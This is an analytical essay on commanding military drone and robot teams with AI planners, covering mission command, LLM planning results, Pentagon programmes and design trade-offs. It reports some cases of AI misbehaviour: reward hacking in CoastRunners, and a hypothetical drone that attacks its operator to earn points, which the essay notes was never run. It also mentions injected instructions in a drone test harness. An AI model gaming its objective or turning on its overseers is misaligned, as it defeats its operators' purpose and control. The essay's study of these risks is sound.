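Armies deliberately give orders with gaps like these. Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates a task and its purpose and leaves most of the method to them. The commander's intent is a short statement of that purpose and the final situation the commander wants. Suppose the intent is to keep enemy reinforcements out of the village until a relief force arrives at dawn. A lieutenant who knows this will open the road to her own side's patrol. She may also keep the road closed after dawn if the relief force is late, even though her order, taken literally, ends at dawn.

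Her judgement depends on more than the order. She and the commander have trained together, so each can roughly predict what the other will do. They have learned the same doctrine, which settles many questions the order does not cover. She can radio back when something is unclear, and she has good reason to ask because she has to answer for the result.

Software has some of this support. Doctrine is the easiest part to supply because developers can store written rules for the software to look up with each order, but this leaves out what officers know and have never written down. A unit can also train with its software, although an update may change how the software interprets the same words. Software can request clarification if its designers allow it, but only about gaps it detects. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write a fluent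 plan that fills a gap in the order without pointing it out.

Software cannot be held accountable, so responsibility stays with the commander and with the people who built and approved the software, even if none of them foresaw the choice it made. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Permissions can partly make up for the missing accountability because they limit in advance what the software may do without being asked.

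Mission command sometimes fails too, even when subordinates have training, doctrine, accountability and a chance to ask questions. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy from carrying away "the guns". Raglan could see from high ground which guns he meant, but the cavalry's commander in the valley could not. When the commander asked, the officer who had brought the order waved an arm in what seemed to be the direction of a different battery, and the Light Brigade charged it.

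### Meeting the goal and defeating its purpose

Software can also follow an order exactly and still defeat its purpose. If it measures "closed" by counting the vehicles that get through, it can get a perfect score by destroying the bridge, but then the relief force can't reach the village at dawn.

The best-known military example is a thought experiment, which illustrates the worry clearly but is not evidence about any system. In 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its own operator for withholding permission to strike. After the story spread as an account of a real simulation, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

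Real tests have produced milder versions. In 2016, OpenAI trained software to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners by rewarding it for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the software scored about 20% more on average than human players. The dogfighting software is a military example of a missing limit, because it won in simulation without being bound by the rules of combat training.

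Both programs learned by maximizing a score. A planner built on a language model instead starts from the words of an order. Its errors in robot tests are often more mundane, such as omitting a requirement or putting two steps in the wrong sequence.

### Language models as planners

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an order for two trucks and a robotic arm. Both trucks have to drive to their destinations at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. The arm should unload them only after they have done this. The language model's first plan started the unloading and the driving together.

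The model had also turned the order into formal rules, one of which required a truck to arrive before the arm reached for its load. A separate program compared the plan with the rules and found the contradiction. Correcting the sequence left another error. The trucks' straight routes cross, and at 1 metre a second both would reach the crossing after about seven seconds. Finding this error requires calculating how the trucks move, because the plan's wording doesn't reveal it. Holding one truck back for a second and a half would keep them just over a metre apart at their closest, and both would still arrive in under 16 seconds.

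Dai and colleagues tested the method in seven kinds of scene. With GPT-5, it produced a plan that the machines could physically carry out for 91.4% of missions, and one that also met the order for 87.9%. About one in 26 executable plans therefore did not do what the person had asked. These plans are more dangerous than a failure to produce an executable plan, because nothing stops the machines from running them. Comparing the plan with the rules cannot catch them all, because the same model writes both and may make the same mistake about the order in each.

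Success also depends on how much structure people add beforehand. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 100% on basic missions, 93% on basic missions that need more advanced code, and 87% on advanced missions. In those trials, each mission description was first put into a standard form using a template written by an expert, which is part of what a play's author does.

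Success also depends on how the models are arranged. In one task from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a team of drones has to read numbers from three signs and add them up before any drone enters a corridor. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as a commander over other models, the team succeeded in eight of ten attempts at the hardest kind of task, compared with one of ten without a commander. Across three commander models, adding a map raised the success rate on the sign task from 23% to 57%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of attempts with reasoning switched on and 40% with it off.

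A unit whose link is jammed may have to use a smaller model that runs on its own computers. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best combination of such models completed only 40% of missions with a single drone. Some missions failed because the drone stopped more than half a metre from the target, even though the commands were valid and it had detected the right object. Small models have improved since then, so the 40% figure is probably out of date.

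Most of these experiments took place in simulation, with few trials of each mission. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) sets a useful standard by judging success from flight evidence and never from the model's own report. It also includes a mission in which the model should refuse an instruction that someone other than the operator has inserted into its input, a risk for any system that takes orders in plain language. In its main comparison, each model attempted each mission five times, and even five successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 57%.

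### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The largest public effort to give such software to troops is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent into actions by vehicles from different makers. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), an earlier Navy event had about a dozen boats perform very simple manoeuvres, and another used choreographed movements.

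Operators enter orders by voice, text or touch. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wanted them to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. One is for vehicles 1 to 5 to take up a particular formation. The other is for vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

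Orders in plain language can differ in how much they specify. The formation order names the vehicles and their arrangement, so a playbook could handle it. The other order leaves more open. A boat uses battery to hold its position against a current, while a small drone saves the most battery by landing, perhaps where it can't see the line. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do once a threat has crossed.

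The orchestrator has to turn the order into a detailed plan for several vehicles and adapt it as new information arrives, without stopping to ask for instructions. It also has to work when communications are intermittent. The guidance requires it to give operators a realistic picture of what they can still communicate with, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

Some competitors divide this work between companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. How much this limits OpenAI's part depends on how much detail the translation adds. If the technology only transcribes "keep this road closed until dawn", another program must supply all the details the command leaves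 out, but if it produces a list of instructions for each drone, it has already supplied most of them. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February, after its entry had succeeded, following an internal ethics review.

The challenge runs in rounds of increasing difficulty and eliminates companies that fail a round. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Workload is a poor measure of how well the software fills gaps in the operator's instructions, because it falls just as much when the software makes a bad choice without asking.

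On 19 November 2026, the department announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish results when the challenge ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It has not yet released success rates, error rates or the number of vehicles that one operator handled.

Public accounts of a related experiment differ on whether a human or a drone chose the targets. On 8 January, one lead drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that the lead drone identifies what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The difference matters because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats these two divisions of work differently.

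### The DASH planning experiments

The Air Force has published more about software that proposes plans to people. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies' software and human crews work on the same battle problems, such as choosing a bomber's route and the refuelling aircraft and air defence suppression to support it. The people choose among the proposals.

In the third of three events in 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable, according to Col. John Ohlund in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

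That comparison is between the best machine and typical people, and Ohlund did not say how many plans either percentage was based on. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Organisers saw no invented facts in the output, but an American officer who took part described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, says the tools are not perfect but participants would love to have them tomorrow.

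The software can also generate more plans than a commander has time to read. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. At half a minute each, one person would need 50 hours to read them all. In practice, a commander would see only the few that the software ranks highest, based on the situation and the commander's intent. If nobody has stated a constraint, the software can rank the right plan too low for the commander to see it.

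Results from 2026 are more limited. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that, after a follow-on event in May, Ohlund described faster decisions as an "initial trend" while the analysis continued. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that Frost has since cited workload data from a later DASH event, in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew. Data on speed and workload do not measure how often a plan misses the commander's purpose.

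### Remedies and their cost in time

Explicit constraints take the least time when a unit writes them in advance as standing rules. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated military checkpoint. In one example, a user orders all assets to the east gate, but a standing rule requires at least one asset at every gate. The system retrieves the three rules that best match the order and gives them to a language model, which drafts a decision that complies with them. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the draft. The best-performing model took 4.17 seconds and succeeded on all ten test commands, but a test that small is compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 26%.

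The system finds rules by comparing their wording with the order's. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both. The order "Keep this road closed until dawn" and the rule "Keep this road free of parked vehicles" share three of ten different words, a score of 0.3. The rule "Let ambulances through every checkpoint" shares no words with the order and scores 0, although it is the rule that matters. A safer design would apply a short list of essential rules to every order.

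Reading the plan back is an old military habit, and it catches misunderstandings that no rule covers. The road order with its eight constraints takes about 24 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. A full schedule for six drones and two robots could take several minutes, and a tired commander would stop listening. Reading back only the choices the software added is quicker. The software should take these choices from the plan it is about to run, because a summary of the order would only repeat the commander's words.

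A read-back does not show whether the vehicles can carry out the plan. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which turns spoken or written orders into plans for robot swarms, warns that a plan can look plausible to a reader but be impossible for the robots' software to execute. Its speech translation also takes about four seconds per command before planning begins.

Simulation can find physical conflicts, such as the two trucks that meet at a crossing. At 100 times real speed, simulating a nine-hour night takes about five and a half minutes, and simulating its first ten minutes takes six seconds. But a person has to define what counts as failure. If the road is still closed at dawn but the software has turned back a simulated ambulance, the simulation reports success unless its author included a check for ambulances.

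Clarifying questions deal with the gaps directly, but asking about all eight at 30 seconds each would take four minutes. Software can save time by asking only when a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Let *e* be the chance that its own choice is wrong, *L* the time lost if it is, and *a* the time needed to ask and get an answer. It should ask when

*e* × *L* > *a*

Suppose a question takes half a minute. If the software has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong stretch of road, and the mistake would take 20 minutes to correct, the expected loss is two minutes, so it should ask. If it has a 2% chance of choosing a poor shift pattern that takes ten minutes to correct, the expected loss is 12 seconds, so it should go ahead. No amount of time saved justifies firing on a civilian car, so that choice needs a fixed rule.

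The calculation works only if the software's estimate of *e* is good. The overconfident targeting program described earlier would have set *e* at 0.1 when the true value was about 0.75, and so would have failed to ask about many choices that needed a question. Questions also take the operator's time away from other vehicles, which lowers fan-out, and the software cannot ask them once the link is down.

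An order given at dusk for the whole night leaves time for all of these checks. The software can ask its questions while the link still works, including what to do if the link fails. A commander under fire may have only a few seconds, which is enough to apply standing rules because someone worked them out beforehand.

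## How the three dimensions limit one another

Standing rules let a commander give a coarse order in a few seconds, but the software must handle any situation the rules don't cover when the commander is busy or out of contact. The choice of control granularity therefore affects how robust the system has to be. Span of control adds further limits. Some of these limits are logical requirements that no design can avoid, while others are tendencies that a good design can weaken, or preferences about how to build a system.

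### Coarse control and robustness

The usual argument is that coarse control needs robustness. Suppose smoke from a burning farm hides two kilometres of the road that a drone is searching. A pilot steering by hand can fly lower or look from the other side, but a drone ordered only to search the road must recognise the smoke and determine that the hidden stretch has not been searched.

However, a drone that follows 150 values typed in before take-off has no instruction about smoke either, although its control is much finer. Under manual control, a pilot is watching and can respond to the smoke. The logical requirement therefore holds at every granularity when nobody can step in, because the mission then depends entirely on how the software responds to the conditions that arise.

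In practice, coarse control tends to make this situation more common. People give coarse orders so that they can attend to something else, and an order such as "until dawn" lasts long enough for the weather or the enemy to change. A designer can reduce the need for robustness by having the software stop and ask, or accept goals only in familiar conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner works from a goal but needs little robustness, because living rooms are much alike and getting stuck does little harm.

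A robust machine can also be finely controlled, so giving it only goals is a design preference. For example, the flight computer of a modern fighter keeps the aircraft stable across a wide range of speeds and altitudes while the pilot moves the stick many times a minute.

### Wide span and robustness

A mission that needs all of its functions fails whenever one of them fails, so it cannot be more reliable than its weakest function. The gap between the mission's reliability and that of its weakest function depends on whether the functions fail together.

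Suppose an aircraft has 12 essential functions and each works on 99% of missions. If they all fail on the same missions, perhaps the jammed ones, 99% of missions still succeed. If they fail independently, only 0.99¹², or about 88.6%, succeed. To raise that to 99%, each function would have to work on about 99.92% of missions.

This calculation omits conflicts between functions that each work properly. If a fifth of the 66 pairs among 12 functions interact, and each interacting pair causes a failure on one mission in a thousand, these conflicts add about 1.3 percentage points to the failure rate, more than any single function does. The real figure varies with the design, so the need for extra robustness across interactions is an empirical tendency.

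A wider span can also make the whole system more robust. Software that runs only the engine can do little about falling oil pressure except reduce power. If it also plans the route, it can choose a shorter way home. Endsley's example of a wide span, software that diagnoses a fault and changes how the aircraft flies, relies on this benefit.

### Wide span and fine control

A person who steers every movement of a camera is deciding where it points, so the camera doesn't count towards the software's span. Fully manual control therefore rules out a wide span by definition. Under programmable control, the person sets the values in advance and the software makes the remaining decisions, so a wide span is possible but may be too much work for the person.

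Suppose each function needs 20 values and each value takes four seconds to enter. Setting up three functions takes four minutes, and setting up 12 takes 16 minutes. If the situation changes every ten minutes and all the values must be entered again, an operator with three functions spends 40% of the time entering values, while an operator with 12 cannot finish before the next change.

This overload is an empirical tendency, because more time or more staff can prevent it. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) mentions a Mars rover that NASA engineers controlled tightly. A rover can sit still while a team on Earth prepares its next commands, but a fighter pilot has no such team and can't pause combat.

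Coarse control also requires enough span to cover the goal. An aircraft told to watch a coast until dawn can do so only if its software runs every function the task involves or somebody else runs the rest. A narrow goal requires little span. A thermostat, for example, runs only one function to hold a set temperature.

### The three dimensions in the fan-out formula

The fan-out formula can show these limits acting together. In the earlier example, each patrol aircraft flies for 600 seconds without attention and then needs 60 seconds of its pilot's time, so one pilot can ideally supervise 11. If coarser commands halve the interaction time, the number rises to

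600/30 + 1 = 21

But suppose the pilot, who now deals with each aircraft less often and more briefly, takes an average of 90 seconds to notice that one needs help. The number then falls to

600/(30 + 90) + 1 = 6

The coarser commands save 30 seconds in each cycle but lose 90. If the pilot noticed problems immediately under the finer commands, switching to the coarser ones saves time overall only when the resulting delay in noticing problems stays below 30 seconds.

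More robust aircraft could make up for the delay by flying longer without help. Neglect time would have to rise from 600 to 2,400 seconds for the pilot to supervise 21 aircraft again. The automation conundrum suggests that the pilot would then watch less closely. If the unnoticed delay stayed at 15% of the neglect time, it would grow to 360 seconds, and the pilot could supervise only about seven aircraft. However long the neglect time, the number would stay below 1/0.15 + 1, or about 7.7.

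The 15% figure is invented, and real delays may not grow in proportion. If they do, improving the alarm helps more than improving the aircraft. Halving the original delay to 45 seconds would raise the fan-out from six to nine with the same aircraft.

Span affects fan-out through neglect time. If an upgrade gives the software a second function that also needs help every 600 seconds on average, the aircraft needs help about every 300 seconds. Even with 30-second interactions and no delays, the fan-out drops from 21 to 11. To keep it at 21, each function would have to run without help for about 1,200 seconds on average.

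### Endsley's prescription and her earlier rules

In 2015, Endsley advised designers to automate at the lowest level necessary and to avoid queuing tasks in advance. In 2018, she listed goal-level control, high robustness and a wide span of control among the requirements for teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

A wide span is compatible with the earlier advice if designers justify each function separately. A fighter pilot can't fly a second aircraft by hand, so automating its flight is necessary. The pilot may still have time to approve that aircraft's targets, in which case the advice favours leaving that decision with the pilot. In the U.S. Air Force volume, Endsley also advised improving the interface first and adding automation only if the workload remained too high.

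Goal-level control is harder to reconcile with Endsley's advice. Software that receives only a goal has to generate options and choose among them, and she told designers to treat both functions with caution. She also cited research in which automated decision making was generally effective only under low workload, which pilots in combat rarely have. The software could propose a plan and wait for approval, but approval takes attention and a working link.

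When a pilot gives the software a goal, the software queues many tasks to carry it out. Following the rule against queuing literally would mean involving the pilot at each step, which would lose much of the time the goal saved. The 2015 volume also allows for systems that queue tasks, but says they should show clearly what they are doing and keep the airman engaged. Goal-based control can meet that weaker condition. The laboratory evidence on queuing mainly shows slower recovery after failures, and it is too limited to rule out goals altogether.

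A designer can therefore follow most of both sets of advice when the pilot has attention to spare and the link works, but the prescription has to take priority when either condition fails. In 2015, Endsley had already listed lost communications among the cases in which software may need to act alone. She gives no evidence for the prescription in her 2018 slides, which also include the conundrum, a prediction that high robustness will leave the pilot less ready to take over. The prescription as a whole is a design preference, best justified in missions where close supervision is impossible.

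### CODE: planning for a lost link

DARPA began Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) because its planners expected an enemy to jam the links to uncrewed aircraft. Existing aircraft needed at least one operator each, and those that lost contact reverted to their last programmed mission. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes the aim as modular software that would tolerate poor communications and fit affordably into existing aircraft. Groups of these aircraft were to find and engage moving targets on land and at sea with minimal supervision.

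An aircraft that loses its link can still follow fine commands given in advance, as the old aircraft did, as long as nothing important changes. But if a missile launcher has moved since take-off, its programmed coordinates are useless, whereas an order to find it would still apply. An operator who expects to lose the link and face a moving enemy therefore needs to give coarse orders, and the software has to be robust enough to work out new details.

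In 2018, DARPA's CODE programme held three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. The aircraft divided the work among themselves and continued to search for targets and engage them in simulation. Some targets were in the original plan and others appeared without warning, all behind a simulated air defence network.

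In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones. During four runs, the test team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS. Scott Wierzbanowski, the programme manager, said one operator could command several aircraft with CODE. J.C. Ledé of the Air Force Research Laboratory described its concept as "play-based tactics", which people could rewrite fairly easily for new missions. CODE therefore depended on behaviours that people had prepared, although the aircraft could adapt them after losing contact.

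DARPA's announcements don't include counts of missed targets or mistaken attacks. Even if all four runs were independent and fully successful, the failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The targets were also virtual, so the runs tested coordination more than the ability to tell a real launcher from a decoy.

The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The team scaled the virtual threats to match, but computing and radio delays don't shrink when an aircraft speeds up. An aircraft takes 100 seconds to cover 3 kilometres at 30 metres a second, but only 10 seconds at 300 metres a second. A group that needs eight seconds to agree on a new plan would use most of that time.

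A simple calculation in slides from a 2016 U.S. Air Force briefing by Zacharias suggests how much robustness would have to improve to replace a supervisor. It pairs a person who is right 90% of the time with a machine that is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and either can make up for the other's, the team fails only when both are wrong, which is 1.5% of the time. When the link between them fails, the machine alone is wrong 15% of the time, so its error rate would have to fall to a tenth of that to match the team's.

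The same slides also consider a team in which both have to be right. It succeeds only 76.5% of the time, so losing the person would raise its success rate. The robustness needed against a lost link therefore depends on whether the supervisor was correcting errors or adding another point at which the mission could fail.

Policy would also have limited a fielded version. The simulated attacks on surprise targets broke no rule, but for real attacks without a communications link, the 2012 directive would have required an operator to select the target group beforehand, unless the Pentagon reviewed the system as an autonomous weapon.

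Naval Air Systems Command took over the software in 2019, along with a laboratory where other services could develop it. The same problem arose with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) recommends resilient links for these aircraft and "comm-out" plans for when the links fail.

### The main systems compared

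| System | Robustness | Span of control | Control granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Works even with an unconscious pilot, if its terrain map is right | One function | No command needed |
| Patriot in 2003 | Misclassified friendly aircraft in crowded airspace | Tracking, classifying and, in automatic mode, launching | Coarse: one mode for the whole battery |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Copes with a lost link, but accounts differ on rough ground | The final approach only | One chosen target per drone |
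| Golden Horde | Flew to a safe point when target data did not arrive | Choosing plays, dividing targets and steering | Plays and priorities loaded before the flight |
| CODE | Continued without a link or GPS, against virtual threats | Navigating, searching, sharing tasks and engaging | Objectives and plays |
| OFFSET, Raytheon team | Network faults and wind disrupted it | Choosing vehicles, planning routes and moving | Group tactics, with adjustments to single vehicles |
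| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | No public failure rate | Flying, combining sensor data and carrying out tasks | Tasks from a fighter pilot, who also decides on weapons |
| Vehicle orchestrator | No published success rate | Turning an order into plans for several vehicles | Anything from a named formation to a goal |

The F-16 system, which runs one function and needs no orders, has the best evidence of robustness. The systems with the widest spans and coarsest commands need robustness most but have the least public evidence of it. Secrecy and the age of the programmes explain part of this gap. Robustness is also harder to show in these systems, because a wide span creates more interactions to test and a coarse command leaves more possible behaviours to check.

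Patriot in 2003 is the clearest example of a bad combination, because in automatic mode it paired very coarse control with brittle classification.

### Who should change the granularity

An adjustable system lets the operator change the granularity of control during a mission. The RoboFlag players described earlier did best when they had both plays and waypoints, and the Mitchell Institute also wanted people to be able to switch how they control uncrewed aircraft during a mission. Designers have to decide whether the operator or the software starts the change.

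*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews the problems with each way of setting the level of control. Leaving it to the operator adds work at busy moments and gives uneven results. Some operators constrain the software so tightly that they waste time, while others leave it so free that its behaviour drifts from what they intended. A complacent operator is also unlikely to take finer control after a failure, because they have not noticed it.

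The 2016 U.S. Air Force slides cite studies from the 1990s in which turning on automation during busy periods increased workload. If handing a function to the software takes 20 seconds and saves five seconds of work a minute, the operator needs four minutes to recover the time. In a two-minute emergency, the handover would therefore add to the operator's total work. The slides also cite a finding that people's use of optional automation was not related to their workload.

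If the software starts the change, it needs a reliable sign that one is due. Hussein and colleagues describe a classification of such signs, which can come from the operator, the system, the environment, the task, or the time and place. A common choice is to add automation once the operator's workload passes a threshold. One study they review found that raising the threshold increased the operator's work, and improved awareness only in some tasks. The right threshold varies with the task and the person. Workload is also difficult to measure in the field. The OFFSET commander's workload score rose while visitors watched, and software that relied on it might have changed the controls in response.

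When the pilot is unconscious or the link is down, software can sensibly take over more of the work without the pilot's approval, because the pilot can't do it. A change to finer control, however, gives the person more work, and a driver may need 27 seconds to recover from a side task before taking over. Software that needs help should therefore request it and keep the vehicle safe until the person accepts.

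People should also be able to take finer control of one function at a time. If a system has 12 functions that each take 80 seconds to set, correcting one takes 80 seconds, but an operator who has to take back all 12 needs 16 minutes.

The X-62A tests of September 2024 are evidence that a change started by software can be gradual, because the monitor blended its fallback with the pilot's commands. This method does not easily extend to switching between goals and plays, because no instrument measures whether a plan still serves the commander's purpose.

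Research on that broader problem is at an early stage. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues present STAR-SKY, a simulation for studying when to move tasks between people and machines. They want to relate that decision to workload, fatigue, trust, doctrine and other factors, and have run a pilot study to provide initial benchmark data.

### Rival schemes

In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy and proposed a different framework. The framework considers which echelons of command use a design, how responsibility shifts during a mission, and the trade-offs between person and machine. Schuette was still presenting it five years later, in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, at a defence technology conference.

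The framework's attention to echelons fills a gap in Endsley's scheme, which usually considers one airman and one system. Control granularity depends on who is giving the order. "Keep this road closed until dawn" is a coarse order to a group of drones but a detail to a brigade commander who wants to hold a whole valley. The framework also suits CODE, where responsibility moves to the aircraft when the link fails. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular combination will work. Designers using it weigh good performance in expected situations against the ability to handle surprises, but they have to work out for themselves how much of each a mission needs.

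Johnson and colleagues criticised levels of autonomy more fundamentally in 2011. They argued that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. The F-16's collision avoidance system is an example. The criticism applies equally to any count of functions.

Software that only finds options may not be less autonomous than software that chooses. If it filters the options and the person has no other way to find them, it greatly influences the decision. This problem arose in the Air Force's planning experiments, where software generated hundreds of plans, far more than a commander could read.

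Their alternative, coactive design, starts from what the people and machines in a team need from each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish hard dependencies, which a joint task requires, from soft ones, which can improve it. For example, if a drone searching a road warns its pilot that it is running late, the pilot has time to send a second drone. The warning is a soft dependency because the drone can search the road without giving it. Designers should make each side's behaviour observable and predictable to the other, and give each side a way to direct the other.

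Meeting one need can create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog helps a blind person avoid obstacles, but the person now has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a goal-level command spares the pilot from specifying each step but creates a need to check how the software interpreted the goal. These new needs help explain why the three dimensions constrain each other.

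Coactive design does not specify how robust a machine has to be when its partner is out of contact, which is the hardest part of CODE's problem. The evidence for coactive design is also limited. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their entry in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams attempted three simulated tasks. The teams differed in their programmers and software as well as their design methods, so a good result could have had several causes.

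Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that more of one need not mean less of the other. He argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. He makes exceptions for devices that must act faster than a person can, such as airbags and some defensive weapons.

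Shneiderman also rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, among others. The two sides differ less on design than this suggests, because both want people to be able to understand and direct automated machines. Shneiderman relies on examples rather than experiments, and his main military example is too simple. He attributes the Patriot shootdowns to excessive autonomy, but training, poor classification and missing identification codes also contributed.

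His main claim is convincing for one machine with an attentive operator, but less so as the number of machines grows. A pilot who supervises 21 aircraft for 30 seconds each in a 630-second cycle gives each one less than 5% of the available time. Good software can make those 30 seconds more effective, but the pilot still cannot control every aircraft closely. If the link fails, the only control left comes from the pilot's earlier orders and the software's limits.
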